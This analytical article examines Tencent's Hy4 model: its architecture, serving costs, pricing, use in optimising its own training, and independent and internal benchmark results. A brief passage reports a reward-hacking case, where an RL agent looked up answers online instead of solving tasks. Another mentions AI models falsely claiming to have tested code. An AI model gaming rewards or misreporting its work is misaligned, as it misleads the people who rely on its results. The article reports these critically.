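Hy4 represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers, and each of its 78 layers adjusts these numbers in two steps. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token on its own.

Most of Hy4's parameters are in the feed-forward networks. The first layer has a single network that processes every token. Each of the other 77 layers instead has 257 small networks, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256, the routed experts, suits the token and runs only the eight with the highest scores. Which tokens go to which expert emerges during training, and developers do not usually assign the experts subjects.

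Hy4 uses 49 billion of its 770 billion parameters, or 6.4%, for each token. The dimensions on the model card account for the other 721 billion. An expert of the usual design has three 6,144-by-2,048 matrices, or about 38 million parameters. Each token skips 248 experts in each of 77 layers, which adds up to 721 billion parameters. Hy4 uses fewer parameters per token than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

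There is no such saving in memory, because the next token may need different experts and a server has to keep all of them loaded. Even the compressed FP8 version needs about 780 gigabytes. vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* uses eight graphics processors in its sample command, so each would have to hold about 97 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 has only 80. The H200 has 141, which leaves about 43 for everything else, mainly the texts the model is working on.

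Hy4 therefore suits a busy server much better than a single user, who would pay for 780 gigabytes of memory and use about a sixteenth of it at any moment. When hundreds of people share a server, their tokens go to different experts, so most of the memory is in use.

### Attention over a million tokens

Hy4 can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as Hy3. That would be very expensive to run with ordinary attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then blends those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. Each layer of Hy4 has 64 attention heads that do this in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server caches them instead of computing them again.

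Tencent limited the size of Hy3's cache with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. According to Tencent, Hy3 preview has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers. The cache therefore holds about 164,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a million-token text would take up 328 gigabytes.

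Hy4 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In each layer, MLA compresses each token's keys and values for all 64 heads into one list of 512 numbers, and the server caches this list instead. The cache for a million tokens takes up about 80 gigabytes, a quarter as much, not counting small extras such as data on each token's position.

MLA requires more arithmetic, because each head works with 512 numbers per earlier token instead of 128. Tencent's team told developers on Reddit that it had long been undecided between GQA and MLA. With caches of the same size, MLA gave better answers. But it needed so much calculation for each number read from the cache that the processors could not keep up during speculative decoding, which produces several tokens per step. DeepSeek's sparse attention removed much of that calculation, and the team chose MLA.

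Sparse attention relies on most of a long text having little bearing on the next token. A small component, the indexer, quickly scores every earlier token for relevance. The full attention calculation then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 0.2% of a million-token text. If the indexer scores an important token too low, such as the "not" in a contract clause hundreds of pages back, that layer cannot use it.

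The indexer still has to scan the whole text, and with a million tokens this takes far more computation than the attention that follows. Hy4 reduces this work with IndexCache, a method from Z.ai that selects tokens in some layers and reuses those selections in others. The method relies on nearby layers needing largely the same tokens.

The table gives rough counts of the multiplications needed to write one token after a million tokens of text, based on the dimensions on the model card. The card does not list how many layers share a selection, so the last row assumes four.

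| Part of the work | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion |
| MLA over all earlier tokens | 5.1 trillion |
| MLA over 2,048 selected tokens | 10 billion |
| Indexer, if all 78 layers make their own selection | 320 billion |
| Indexer, if four layers share each selection | 80 billion |

Without sparse attention, Hy4 would use about a hundred times as much computation on the earlier text as on its active parameters. The indexer's multiplications also take less computation than the others if it uses less precise numbers, as DeepSeek's does. None of this makes much difference for a short question, and with fewer than 2,048 tokens, sparse attention leaves nothing out.

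### Guessing several tokens ahead

A model normally writes one token at a time, and for each one the processors have to fetch the active parameters from memory. When a server has few requests to handle, fetching takes longer than calculating, which leaves much of the computing power idle for speculative decoding to use.

Hy4 has an extra layer that predicts the next few tokens using little compute. This layer has 10 billion parameters, of which 0.7 billion are active. The full model then checks all the predictions in one pass, keeps those before the first mistake and adds the next token itself. This does not reduce the quality of the text, because the full model checks every predicted token.

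Tencent recommends three guesses at a time. If each guess had an 80% chance of being right when the ones before it were right, Hy4 would write almost three tokens per pass on average. The gain shrinks when the text is hard to predict or the server is busy.

### Techniques from DeepSeek and Z.ai

Tencent acknowledges on the model card that the architecture was "inspired by DeepSeek and GLM" (GLM is Z.ai's model family). The commentator 翔哥 (2026) calls that an understatement in *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* and traces both the sparse attention and the extra prediction layer to DeepSeek.

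翔哥 adds a fourth technique. In most models, each layer adds its result to a single list of numbers kept for each token. Hy4 keeps four such lists in parallel, so more information can pass from layer to layer. DeepSeek had already published a similar design in which the model learns how to mix the lists, under a constraint that keeps the numbers stable. Tencent's version is simpler and passes each list on unmixed.

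翔哥 argues that this makes Tencent an integrator of other companies' ideas. Tencent's own contributions are its post-training, the data it built with experts, and its development of the model together with WorkBuddy. 翔哥 also warns that Tencent would be stranded if DeepSeek stopped publishing its research. That seems too strong, since Tencent can keep using everything already published, and Z.ai publishes methods too. But Tencent might have to find the next improvement itself.

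Combining the parts was also difficult. One of Tencent's researchers said the move from Hy3 to Hy4 was very hard. The team ran fewer ablations (experiments that change one element at a time to see its effect) than it wanted, and starting the main training run felt like betting everything on one hand, but the run went surprisingly smoothly. Even 翔哥 praises the team's taste in choosing what to borrow.

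Borrowing also made Hy4 easier to run. Tencent's command for vLLM uses FlashMLA, a DeepSeek library for this kind of attention, so hosting companies that serve DeepSeek's models already know much of the software. Hy4 and GLM-5.3 are nearly the same size and share much of their design, so any difference in quality between them probably comes mostly from data and training.

### Hy4 flash and shorter reasoning

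The smaller Hy4 flash differs from Hy4 in more than size. According to 凤凰网, 64 billion of its 224 billion parameters belong to Engram, a kind of memory that DeepSeek researchers published in January 2026. Engram lets the model look up stored information about short sequences of tokens, which takes very little computation, instead of working it out each time. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also has a large memory for short sequences.

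Flash also combines different kinds of attention and uses a variant of mixture of experts called LatentMoE, in which the experts work on a compressed version of each token. Tencent puts Flash's cache at about one twenty-fourth the size of Hy3's and one-sixth the size of Hy4's. These figures fit the calculation above, in which Hy4's cache was a quarter of the size of Hy3's. By the same calculation, Flash's cache would need about 13 gigabytes for a million tokens. In Tencent's internal tests, Flash generated more than 150 tokens per second, helped by weights compressed to four bits and its own module for guessing upcoming tokens.

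After pre-training, Tencent first trained flash by distillation, using Hy4's solutions. It then used reinforcement learning to control the length of flash's reasoning, presumably by scoring correct solutions higher when they took fewer tokens. This cut the output needed for a task by about half.

Tencent's team has not yet solved this problem for Hy4 itself. When asked on Reddit which behaviour was hardest to improve in post-training, it said overthinking. For example, when Willison asked the preview to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model's reasoning included whether to add a helmet, sunglasses and water, all of which it decided against. The preview had only two settings, long reasoning or none. The team said that it wanted the flagship to be as capable as possible and that Hy4's long solutions were useful for training flash, but that it was working on the model's efficiency.

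Developers on Reddit also questioned flash's share of active parameters. It uses 5.4% of its parameters for each token, whereas DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 1.4% when reading and 2.9% when writing, not counting its separate memory. One developer asked whether Tencent could lower the share to make the model faster, and another proposed a model with 200 billion parameters and only 3 billion active. A Tencent researcher replied that fewer active parameters would not necessarily let a data centre handle more requests, and that if the processors had computing power to spare, it was better to use it for a more capable model.

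The first developer pointed out that home computers are different. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI, reads about 273 gigabytes per second from memory. With four-bit weights, 12 billion active parameters take up 6 gigabytes, so the machine could write at most about 45 tokens per second without guessing tokens ahead. With 3 billion active parameters, the limit would be about 180. The researcher agreed and said Tencent would design its models for personal devices differently. Flash is therefore a data-centre model that some people can run at home, although Tencent now also offers a compressed version for desktop computers.

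### The price of an agent's work

Tencent set the preview's API price at $0.834 per million tokens of new input, $0.042 for cached input and $2.501 for output. The final Hy4 costs the same, at 6, 0.3 and 18 yuan, 财经网 reported at the launch. Flash costs $0.070, $0.003 and $0.281, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs*. Flash's prices in yuan were unchanged on 2 December, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿，flash上线首日已破50万亿* (2026).

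The price of cached input matters most for an agent, because the agent resends the whole history of its task to the model at each step. The table shows the cost of the long programming job used earlier to compare DeepSeek and Alibaba, which has 10 million cached input tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
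| Hy4 preview | $0.42 | $0.83 | $0.50 | $1.75 |
| Hy4 | $0.42 | $0.83 | $0.50 | $1.75 |
| Hy4 flash | $0.03 | $0.07 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.03 | $0.15 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.06 | $0.30 | $0.24 | $0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $5.70 |

At full price for all 11 million input tokens, the job would cost $9.67 with Hy4. The cache discount cuts that by more than four-fifths. Hy4 is much cheaper than Alibaba's flagship, but DeepSeek's model costs a third as much as Hy4 at peak times and about a sixth as much off-peak.

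Tencent also measured the cost per task on WorkIndex, an internal test based on typical WorkBuddy tasks such as editing presentations and repairing spreadsheets. On average, flash cost about one-twentieth as much as Hy4 and one-thirteenth as much as the preview. Hy4 therefore cost roughly one and a half times as much per task as the preview. The price per token was the same, so Hy4 must have used more tokens. A customer who switched from the preview to Hy4 probably paid more, though they may have received better work.

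Flash's list prices are between a ninth and a fifteenth of Hy4's, so they do not fully explain the twentyfold difference either. The rest is consistent with flash's shorter output. On the same test, flash cost an eighth as much as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to 凤凰网. The gap was smaller in a blind test by 85 Tencent employees, where flash cost 0.26 yuan per task and DeepSeek's October version cost 1.2 yuan (江, 2026, *抢先实测腾讯Hy4 flash，一口气做出黄仁勋MV，比DeepSeek更便宜*).

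In both tests, Tencent chose tasks that resemble the office work it built flash for, so customers with other kinds of work may save less. Costs also vary widely between tests. In another Tencent comparison, an automated task cost 0.038 yuan with flash and about 24 times as much with Hy4, though Hy4 scored higher, according to EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026).

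Still, the cost difference is large enough to justify using both models. Tencent recommends flash for searches, documents and presentations, and Hy4 for long software projects. On WorkIndex, a task cost about 0.2 yuan with flash, which implies about 4 yuan with Hy4. A company with 1,000 such tasks a day would pay about 4,000 yuan a day to run them all on Hy4, or about 580 yuan if flash could handle 900 of them.

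A company can also run the weights itself. If the company in Munich rented eight large enough processors at $3 an hour each, it would pay $576 a day whether or not anyone used the model. For the same money, it could buy about 330 of the long programming jobs above through Tencent's API. A law firm that asks a few dozen questions a day would use far less than that, so it would not save money by running its own server, though it might still want one to keep its contracts private.

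### Why 770 billion

Tencent's team claimed that smaller models can beat larger ones and are cheaper to train, and that its researchers learn more in the process.

Hy4 has about half as many active parameters as either Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, so it needs about half as much computation per token, before counting attention. The difference in memory is even greater. At one byte per parameter, K3 would need 350 gigabytes on each of eight processors, more than twice what an H200 has. A company running K3 would have to spread it over several servers, which makes it harder for small hosting companies to offer.

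DeepSeek's V4-Pro has twice as many parameters as Hy4 but uses the same amount of computation per token. Its extra experts give it more room for knowledge and specialised skills, and almost the only extra resource they require is memory.

DeepSeek's own results offer some support for Tencent's argument, because V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro with about a third of the parameters, not counting the separate memory. But V4.1-Flash was also newer and had a different design. Tencent's comparison has the same weakness. If Hy4 beats a larger rival, the reason may be better data or more post-training, and a larger model with the same training might do better still. To settle the question, a company would have to train models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods.

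Hy4's size seems sensible for 2026, but Tencent plans larger models. It did not say how large they would be, and said it could still improve Hy4 through more reinforcement learning. Tencent may have kept Hy4 smaller partly to save time. It released Hy4 preview less than two months after the finished Hy3, and a model three times as large would have needed far more computing power to train on the same amount of text.

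### Hy4's part in its own development

When Tencent released the preview of Hy4 in August, it said the model had helped to optimise training methods, data, evaluation and low-level code. The model proposed changes, ran experiments and used the results in the next round. Tencent called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop", meaning that AI helps to build better AI, which can then help even more.

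The most concrete result was in inference, or running a finished model. The preview analysed what was slowing down its own inference system and raised throughput by 31.8% over several rounds of changes. These included merging calculation steps, so that the processors did not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back, and improving communication between processors. At the same hourly hardware cost, 31.8% more tokens would make each token about 24% cheaper. The gain is less impressive if engineers had not already tuned the system, because an untuned system is easier to speed up.

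For research of this kind, Tencent has a separate framework, Hyra (Hunyuan Research Agent), which directs a model through long series of experiments. 凤凰网's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026) describes the first version, from July, as a continuous loop that proposes new solutions based on earlier results. In a benchmark that measures how quickly a small language model can be trained to a fixed level of accuracy, Hyra reached 76.4 seconds, faster than any published result. It also set a record for speeding up 235 small programs that run on graphics processors.

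Hyra 2.0 followed on 2 November, two days before Hy4. Tencent now wanted it to build and improve reusable research tools instead of mainly solving individual problems. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元发布AI科研系统Hyra 2.0* (2026) describes three levels of agents. The top level discusses goals with human researchers. Below it, each "mission" agent follows one research question over a long period and decides which approaches to pursue. Worker agents read code, run experiments and analyse failures, and they can challenge the mission agent's judgement. The system saves successful methods for later projects.

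Tencent said at the launch that Hy4, with Hyra 2.0, had optimised the pre-training system for smaller models with the same architecture. On Reddit, the team added that Hy4 had then trained a small model on its own, and that this model did better on several tests. But the team said most of the improvement came from higher throughput, meaning the machines got more done in the same time, and that Hy4 was not yet good enough at judging which training methods were worth trying.

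Higher throughput is valuable because a faster system can train a model on more text or run more experiments for the same money. Improving it is also relatively easy to automate, since an agent can measure the speed after every change and keep the changes that help. But a given processor can only run so fast, so these gains get harder to find. For self-improvement to continue, the model would also have to get better at choosing research ideas, which take much longer to test.

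A good score can mislead. In the team's example from reinforcement learning, an agent with internet access may look up the answer instead of solving the problem. Researchers had to block that shortcut before they could tell whether the model had learned anything. An automated researcher that picks its own experiments could find similar shortcuts, and people would still have to check its results. Tencent is already working on Hyra 3.0.

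## How close Hy4 comes to the frontier

Hy4 is one of the best open-weight models, but it is well behind the best models overall. The fullest set of outside results is in *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* by Vals AI, which tests language models on professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and software. Hy4 scored 59.35% on Vals AI's main index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 62.52%. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from Anthropic that Vals AI tested soon afterwards, scored 71.31%.

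Tencent claims only that Hy4 is one of the world's leading open-source models, a group that excludes every closed model. Yicai Global reported that when a developer on Reddit asked whether the team could catch up with the most advanced models despite a limited supply of chips, the team replied that it was squeezing the most out of its resources to reach the frontier. That implies it isn't there yet. The press has used the word "frontier" more loosely, as in the headline *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026). If the frontier means the strongest models that anyone can use in December 2026, it consists of Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

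### Tencent's blind test of the preview

When Tencent released the Hy4 preview in August, it described the model as "at the open-source frontier". It cited as evidence a blind test in which 163 of its own experts graded answers to 203 engineering tasks. The preview averaged 2.99 points out of 4, compared with 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. Tencent also published the percentages of tasks that the preview won, tied and lost.

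| | Against GLM-5.3 | Against Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview better | 95 tasks | 104 tasks |
| Tie | 26 | 16 |
| Rival better | 82 | 83 |
| Probability of a split this uneven if the models were equally good | About 0.4 | About 0.14 |

The last row comes from a sign test, which checks whether a lead could be luck. The test leaves out ties and treats each remaining task as a fair coin toss, on the assumption that the two models are equally good. In the comparison with GLM-5.3, 177 tasks remain, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 95 to 82 roughly four times in ten. It would produce a split at least as uneven as the one against Kimi K3 about one time in seven.

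Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they call a difference real. To meet that threshold against GLM-5.3, the preview would have needed about 103 wins and 74 losses. At the preview's actual win rate, Tencent would have needed around 800 tasks to show that the lead was more than chance. The test doesn't show that the models are equal either, because the preview's true share of wins, leaving out ties, could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 61%.

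This calculation counts each of the 203 tasks as one independent judgement, which may be too generous. If some experts graded several tasks and preferred one model's style, their grades would tend to favor that model, and the tasks would amount to fewer than 203 independent judgements. But if several experts graded each task, each verdict would be more reliable than a single opinion.

Blind grading prevents experts from favouring a model because it is Tencent's, but it does not make the choice of tasks neutral. Tencent worked with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts to build the preview's training data around their work. It then had its own staff grade the model on engineering tasks. A model trained this way should do well by Tencent's idea of good engineering, which is useful for Tencent's engineers, but engineers at other companies may want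 something different.

Tencent also chose which models to compare with Hy4. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were strong competitors in August, but the published results do not include any closed model or Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba had already released.

The preview scored between its two rivals in outside tests. On the Vals AI index it scored 53.21%, slightly above Kimi K3's 52.96% but far below GLM-5.3's 59.73%. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests agents on tax work, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, the preview 18.3% and Kimi K3 13.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led that test with 38.3%. These tests used different tasks from Tencent's, so they don't directly contradict its results, but GLM-5.3 looks like the stronger model outside engineering. Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* called the preview's margin slim and the picture from third-party benchmarks "messier".

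The preview also had trouble with long tasks on the command line, where a user or an agent controls a computer by typing instructions. It completed 15 of 77 tasks in Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0, or just under a fifth, according to a result that a user submitted to the model's page on Hugging Face.

### The finance test of the final Hy4

Tencent ran a better test on the final model. The Hy team and Tencent's financial technology division had 213 finance professionals grade answers to 579 tasks from real work, again without knowing which model had written each answer. According to Tencent, 153 of the graders came from other institutions, and about 70% had more than five years' experience. Hy4 averaged 3.04, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both 2.68.

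Hy4's lead of 0.36 over Kimi and GLM is too large to be luck. Its lead of 0.07 over DeepSeek is less certain, because Tencent did not publish how much the grades varied from task to task. If the difference between two models' grades on the same task had a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the average difference over 579 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.04. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 0.07 about one time in eleven. The lead over Kimi and GLM would be nearly nine standard errors.

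Using outside graders addressed one weakness of the preview's test, but Tencent was still testing Hy4 on work it had trained the model to do. The training included tens of thousands of finance tasks from fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investing. Having bankers evaluate a model trained for bankers is reasonable. But a hospital or a law firm can learn little about Hy4 from the result, and it is weak evidence that Hy4 is the best open model in general.

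Even within finance, the results from Vals AI are mixed. Hy4 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Finance Agent, by 64.70% to 61.49%, which fits Tencent's result. But two other open-weight models scored higher than Hy4, and a third, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, soon took first place among open-weight models with 67.54%. Hy4 also beat Kimi on tax work, by 34.40% to 24.87%. On Earnings Modeling Bench, Kimi scored 70.00% and Hy4 66.18%, which placed Hy4 28th out of 38 models. Tencent can fairly say that Hy4 is good at finance, but Hy4 is not the "top-performing open-source model" on every finance test, as it was on Tencent's.

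### What Tencent's other tests measure

Tencent published several more results with the launch, most of which compare Hy4 with the preview. Its hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. Those are large improvements if they carry over to customers' use. Radar Digital pointed out that the hallucination figures are Tencent's own and that nobody else has validated them.

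The finished Hy3 had a hallucination rate of 5.4% in Tencent's internal tests in July. If Tencent used the same test for Hy4, the new model hallucinates more often than Hy3. Tencent may well have used a harder test, in which case the two figures can't be compared. Either way, the fall from 12.95% looks more impressive because it is measured from the unfinished preview.

Hy4 improved on the preview by 19.1% on a game development test called GameDev and by 9.8% on one called GameLogic, but Dotson noted that Tencent had not released the underlying scores. A 19.1% improvement could mean a rise from 20 to about 24 or from 70 to about 83. The financial AI company Rabyte measured a gain of 12.03 percentage points on its own investment research test, but that result was also reported without the scores.

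Tencent tested Hy4 on scientific work using TenureTrail, a set of 123 tasks from seven disciplines. The company said Hy4 did especially well in areas such as mathematical construction and physical modelling, but the launch announcement gives no scores.

Hy4 averaged 83.18 points on office work in WorkBuddy and passed 96.15% of the tasks. It ranked first in nine of twelve kinds of work, but only among models on the mainland Chinese market, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini because their developers do not offer them there. The ranking is the right comparison for a WorkBuddy customer in Shenzhen, but it does not measure how far Hy4 is from the frontier.

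WorkIndex, Tencent's internal test of office tasks, is harder. Tencent reports that the flagship scored 51.4 and Hy4 flash scored 42.1, about four-fifths as much, at a small fraction of the cost. The 96.15% pass rate and the 51.4 score both describe Hy4 on office tasks, which shows how much a result depends on the standard the tester sets.

Tencent published one comparison with a closed American model. In the blind test by 85 employees who use WorkBuddy, flash averaged 2.79 out of 4 on 259 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, averaged 2.81. With so few tasks, a difference of 0.02 is a tie, which is a respectable result for flash even though the employees were grading work in their own company's product. But Haiku is far below Anthropic's best model, so the test places flash near the leading small models and doesn't show where the flagship stands.

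An outside developer recommended flash on Reddit after running it on a private set of tests. He had built the tests from mistakes that AI had made in his programming work, such as overlooking a problem in a code review or saying it had tested code when it had not. Flash was the first model to pass them all, and it was faster than similar models he had tried. Because the tests are private, no AI developer can have trained a model on them, but they come from one person's experience and favour models that happen to avoid the mistakes he collected.

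### Hy4 among open-weight models

Vals AI runs all its tests itself and had no part in Hy4's training. Its evaluation, which Radar Digital dates to 4 November, put Hy4 13th among 33 models and fourth among those with open weights. The table compares Hy4 with other models on the index and three of the individual tests. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents carry out tasks on the command line.

| Model | Vals Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Earnings Modeling Bench | Tax Agent Bench |
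|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | 53.21% | 8.08% | – | – |
| Hy4 | 59.35% | 39.39% | 66.18% | 34.40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.73% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 61.26% | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 62.52% | 63.64% | 70.00% | 24.87% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 63.20% | 48.49% | 70.83% | 40.35% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 67.66% | 63.13% | 76.03% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 70.87% | 61.62% | 76.46% | 54.89% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71.31% | 65.15% | 77.38% | 32.09% |

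The top four open-weight models on the index are within 3.2 points of each other. Hy4 is near the bottom of this group, practically level with GLM-5.3. The next models are Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro with 57.81%, France's Mistral Large 4 with 56.42% and Inkling 2 Small with 56.08%.

These results also include Alibaba, which Tencent had left out of its own comparisons. A September version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 59.05% on the index, 0.3 points less than Hy4. Alibaba has since released Qwen 4 Max, which beat Hy4 by almost four points and became the best Chinese model on the index. That makes Tencent's claim to be at the top level in China harder to defend, though it may not affect Hy4's rank among downloadable models, since Vals AI did not describe Qwen 4 Max as open-weight.

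Hy4's most striking improvement was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the preview had solved about one task in twelve and the final model solved about two in five. That put it second among open-weight models, 24 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's own score had risen from 17.17% with Kimi K3, after heavy additional post-training. Yicai Global reported that Tencent's team told developers Hy4 was meant for general use, unlike models that lean towards coding. That may explain part of the gap with Kimi.

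The way Vals AI ran Hy4 may have lowered its score. Vals AI used the model through OpenRouter with a listed maximum output of 64,000 tokens, compared with 262,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that reasons at length is more likely to reach a low limit before it finishes. The choice of host can also affect scores. When Vals AI compared hosts of the same open-weight models, overall accuracy was about the same everywhere, but Kimi K3 scored 60.6% on legal tasks through one host and 75.8% through Moonshot's own API. GLM-5.3's lead over Hy4 is less than half a point, which is too small to mean much.

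Hy4 did better in Agent Arena, a ranking by the company Arena that compares models on long tasks users gave to agents. It was the best Chinese model in the ranking, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). Arena looked at more than 12,000 Hy4 sessions, assessing whether the agent completed the task, satisfied the user, followed instructions and used its tools reliably. Hy4's overall score, which Arena calls net improvement, was +5.4%, compared with +1.1% for the preview.

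Arena still listed Hy4 as proprietary at the time, but had said that with open weights it could compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro for the lead among open models. Hy4 was already ahead of Kimi in Arena's 6 November ranking, so it probably became the top open-weight model on Arena when Tencent released the weights two weeks later, unless the order had changed by then.

Agent Arena and the Vals Index thus rank Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in opposite order. Vals AI sets its own tasks, many of them in finance, law and coding, and checks the results against fixed criteria. Arena's users bring their own work and react to what the agent does. Tencent's focus on users' experience in WorkBuddy should help Hy4 more in Arena's test than on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems the better choice for difficult work on the command line. For ordinary tasks in which a person corrects the agent as it works, Hy4 may be as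 good or better, and it costs less than half as much per task in Arena's data.

User satisfaction is also an imperfect measure. Someone who asks for a market analysis may be happy with a tidy report and never notice that one of its numbers is wrong. A test with fixed answers catches that error, but an agent can get every answer right and still be maddening to work with.

### How far the best closed models are ahead

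The Agent Arena ranking that Tencent cited to its investors put Hy4 13th among all models. Arena also ranks laboratories, and Tencent came fifth on that list, the only Chinese laboratory in the top five. Customers still had twelve higher-ranked models to choose from, all made by four companies outside China if Arena ranks laboratories by their best model, as it appears to.

Hy4's rank varied by category. In an earlier update, when it was 14th overall, 凤凰网 put it 11th for tasks that users confirmed as successful, 14th for changing course after a correction, and 18th for the balance of praise and complaints. It was 20th for reliability in running commands, up from 41st for the preview, which agrees with the large gain Vals AI found on Terminal-Bench. Hy4 seems to complete tasks somewhat more often than users would expect from how it behaves while working.

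Hy4 scored about 59% on the Vals Index and Claude Fable 5.2 about 71%, so Hy4 missed roughly 1.4 times as many points. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same as Fable, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about eight points ahead of Hy4. Hy4 scored closer to cheaper closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (60.17%) and Meta's Muse Ember (60.48%).

The gap also depends on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable solved 65.15% of the tasks, 26 points more than Hy4. Kimi K3.1 Pro was within two points of Fable, so an open-weight model can come very near the frontier in at least one demanding kind of work. In tax work, Hy4 scored higher than Fable, 34.40% to 32.09%, but both were far below Gemini 4 Neon. Hy4 also scored higher than Fable on a legal-agent test from the company Harvey, 12.50% to 5.00%.

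Those two results show that the frontier is uneven, but they don't establish that Hy4 is better than Fable at legal or tax work. On tests where most models fail most of the time, scores can depend on habits such as how readily a model commits to a conclusion. Vals AI found that GPT-6.1 Terra often lost points in law and tax by declining to state conclusions that the facts supported. Fable cost about ten times as much as Hy4 per test, so a customer with one particular kind of work should test several models on it before paying for the most expensive one.

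Hy4's rank has also slipped since its launch. Seven newer models, including Fable 5.2, Qwen 4 Max, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, have scored higher on the index. Together with the twelve that were already ahead, they would put Hy4 in about 20th place. Its score has not changed since early November, and it is just as useful to someone who has built a product on it.

### The benchmarks Tencent left out

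During the Reddit session, developers asked why Tencent had not published Hy4's results on familiar benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. The team answered that these tests were old and saturated, with the leading models all scoring near the top, Yicai Global reported. It said it preferred newer, harder tests such as Agents' Last Exam and relied on various internal evaluations to improve its models.

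GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, can hardly separate Hy4 from its rivals any more. Tencent's Hugging Face page for the preview lists a score of 92.3%, or about 183 correct answers. (Outside users can submit results to such pages, so Tencent may not have entered the score itself.) A better model could answer only about 15 more questions correctly, and chance alone can easily move a score of 92% by two points in either direction. A low score could still reveal a bad model.

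Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, has drawn the same conclusion about other benchmarks. It replaced three widely used tests in its Intelligence Index because the top models had largely mastered them, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The new tests measure how well models do economically useful work, recall facts without guessing and reason through problems.

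The answer is less convincing for SWE-bench. In July, Tencent published a score of 78% for Hy3 on SWE-bench Verified, so Hy3 still failed more than a fifth of the tasks. Hy4 may have solved most of the tasks Hy3 failed, but then its score would have been worth showing. Tencent also had familiar coding tests to choose from besides the oldest version of SWE-bench, since the preview's page has entries for two newer ones, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

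Tencent did not apply the argument about high scores to its own tests, either. The 96.15% pass rate in WorkBuddy is closer to 100% than the 92.3% score on GPQA Diamond, so if scores near the maximum are weak evidence of a model's ability, the WorkBuddy result is weak evidence too.

The larger problem is that nobody outside Tencent can repeat WorkIndex or the hallucination test, which took the place of familiar benchmarks. GPQA's questions, by contrast, are public, so anyone with access to Hy4 can check Tencent's score, even on their own machines, because the weights are online. However, public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. A private test avoids that, but readers then have to trust the company that runs it, which in this case is also selling the model.

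Tencent could satisfy both sides by publishing a few saturated benchmarks as a basic check and letting an outside company run the hard ones. This has partly happened already, since the results from Vals AI and Arena cover demanding work on which models still differ widely, and neither company needed Tencent to publish anything. Hy4 gained more on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on any benchmark in Tencent's announcement, but it still scored far below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

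### Long reasoning and weak prose

Tencent's team admitted that the final Hy4 still overthinks, as the preview did. Users therefore wait longer and pay for more tokens, sometimes without getting a better answer. Users have also complained about overthinking in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models in the world.

Hy4's long reasoning makes its test results harder to interpret. Extra reasoning often helps with difficult problems, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize the time it takes. But an agent that takes twenty minutes to fix a spreadsheet may be less useful than one that does a slightly worse job in five. Arena's users can complain about slowness, which may partly explain why Hy4 ranks lower for praise and complaints than for success.

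The other admitted weakness is writing. One developer told Tencent's team that he would switch from Qwen to Hy if the model explained things more clearly and wrote more readably. A researcher agreed and said that a good example can be worth five paragraphs. The team has made creative writing and readability priorities, and wants the models to sound more human and use fewer stock phrases.

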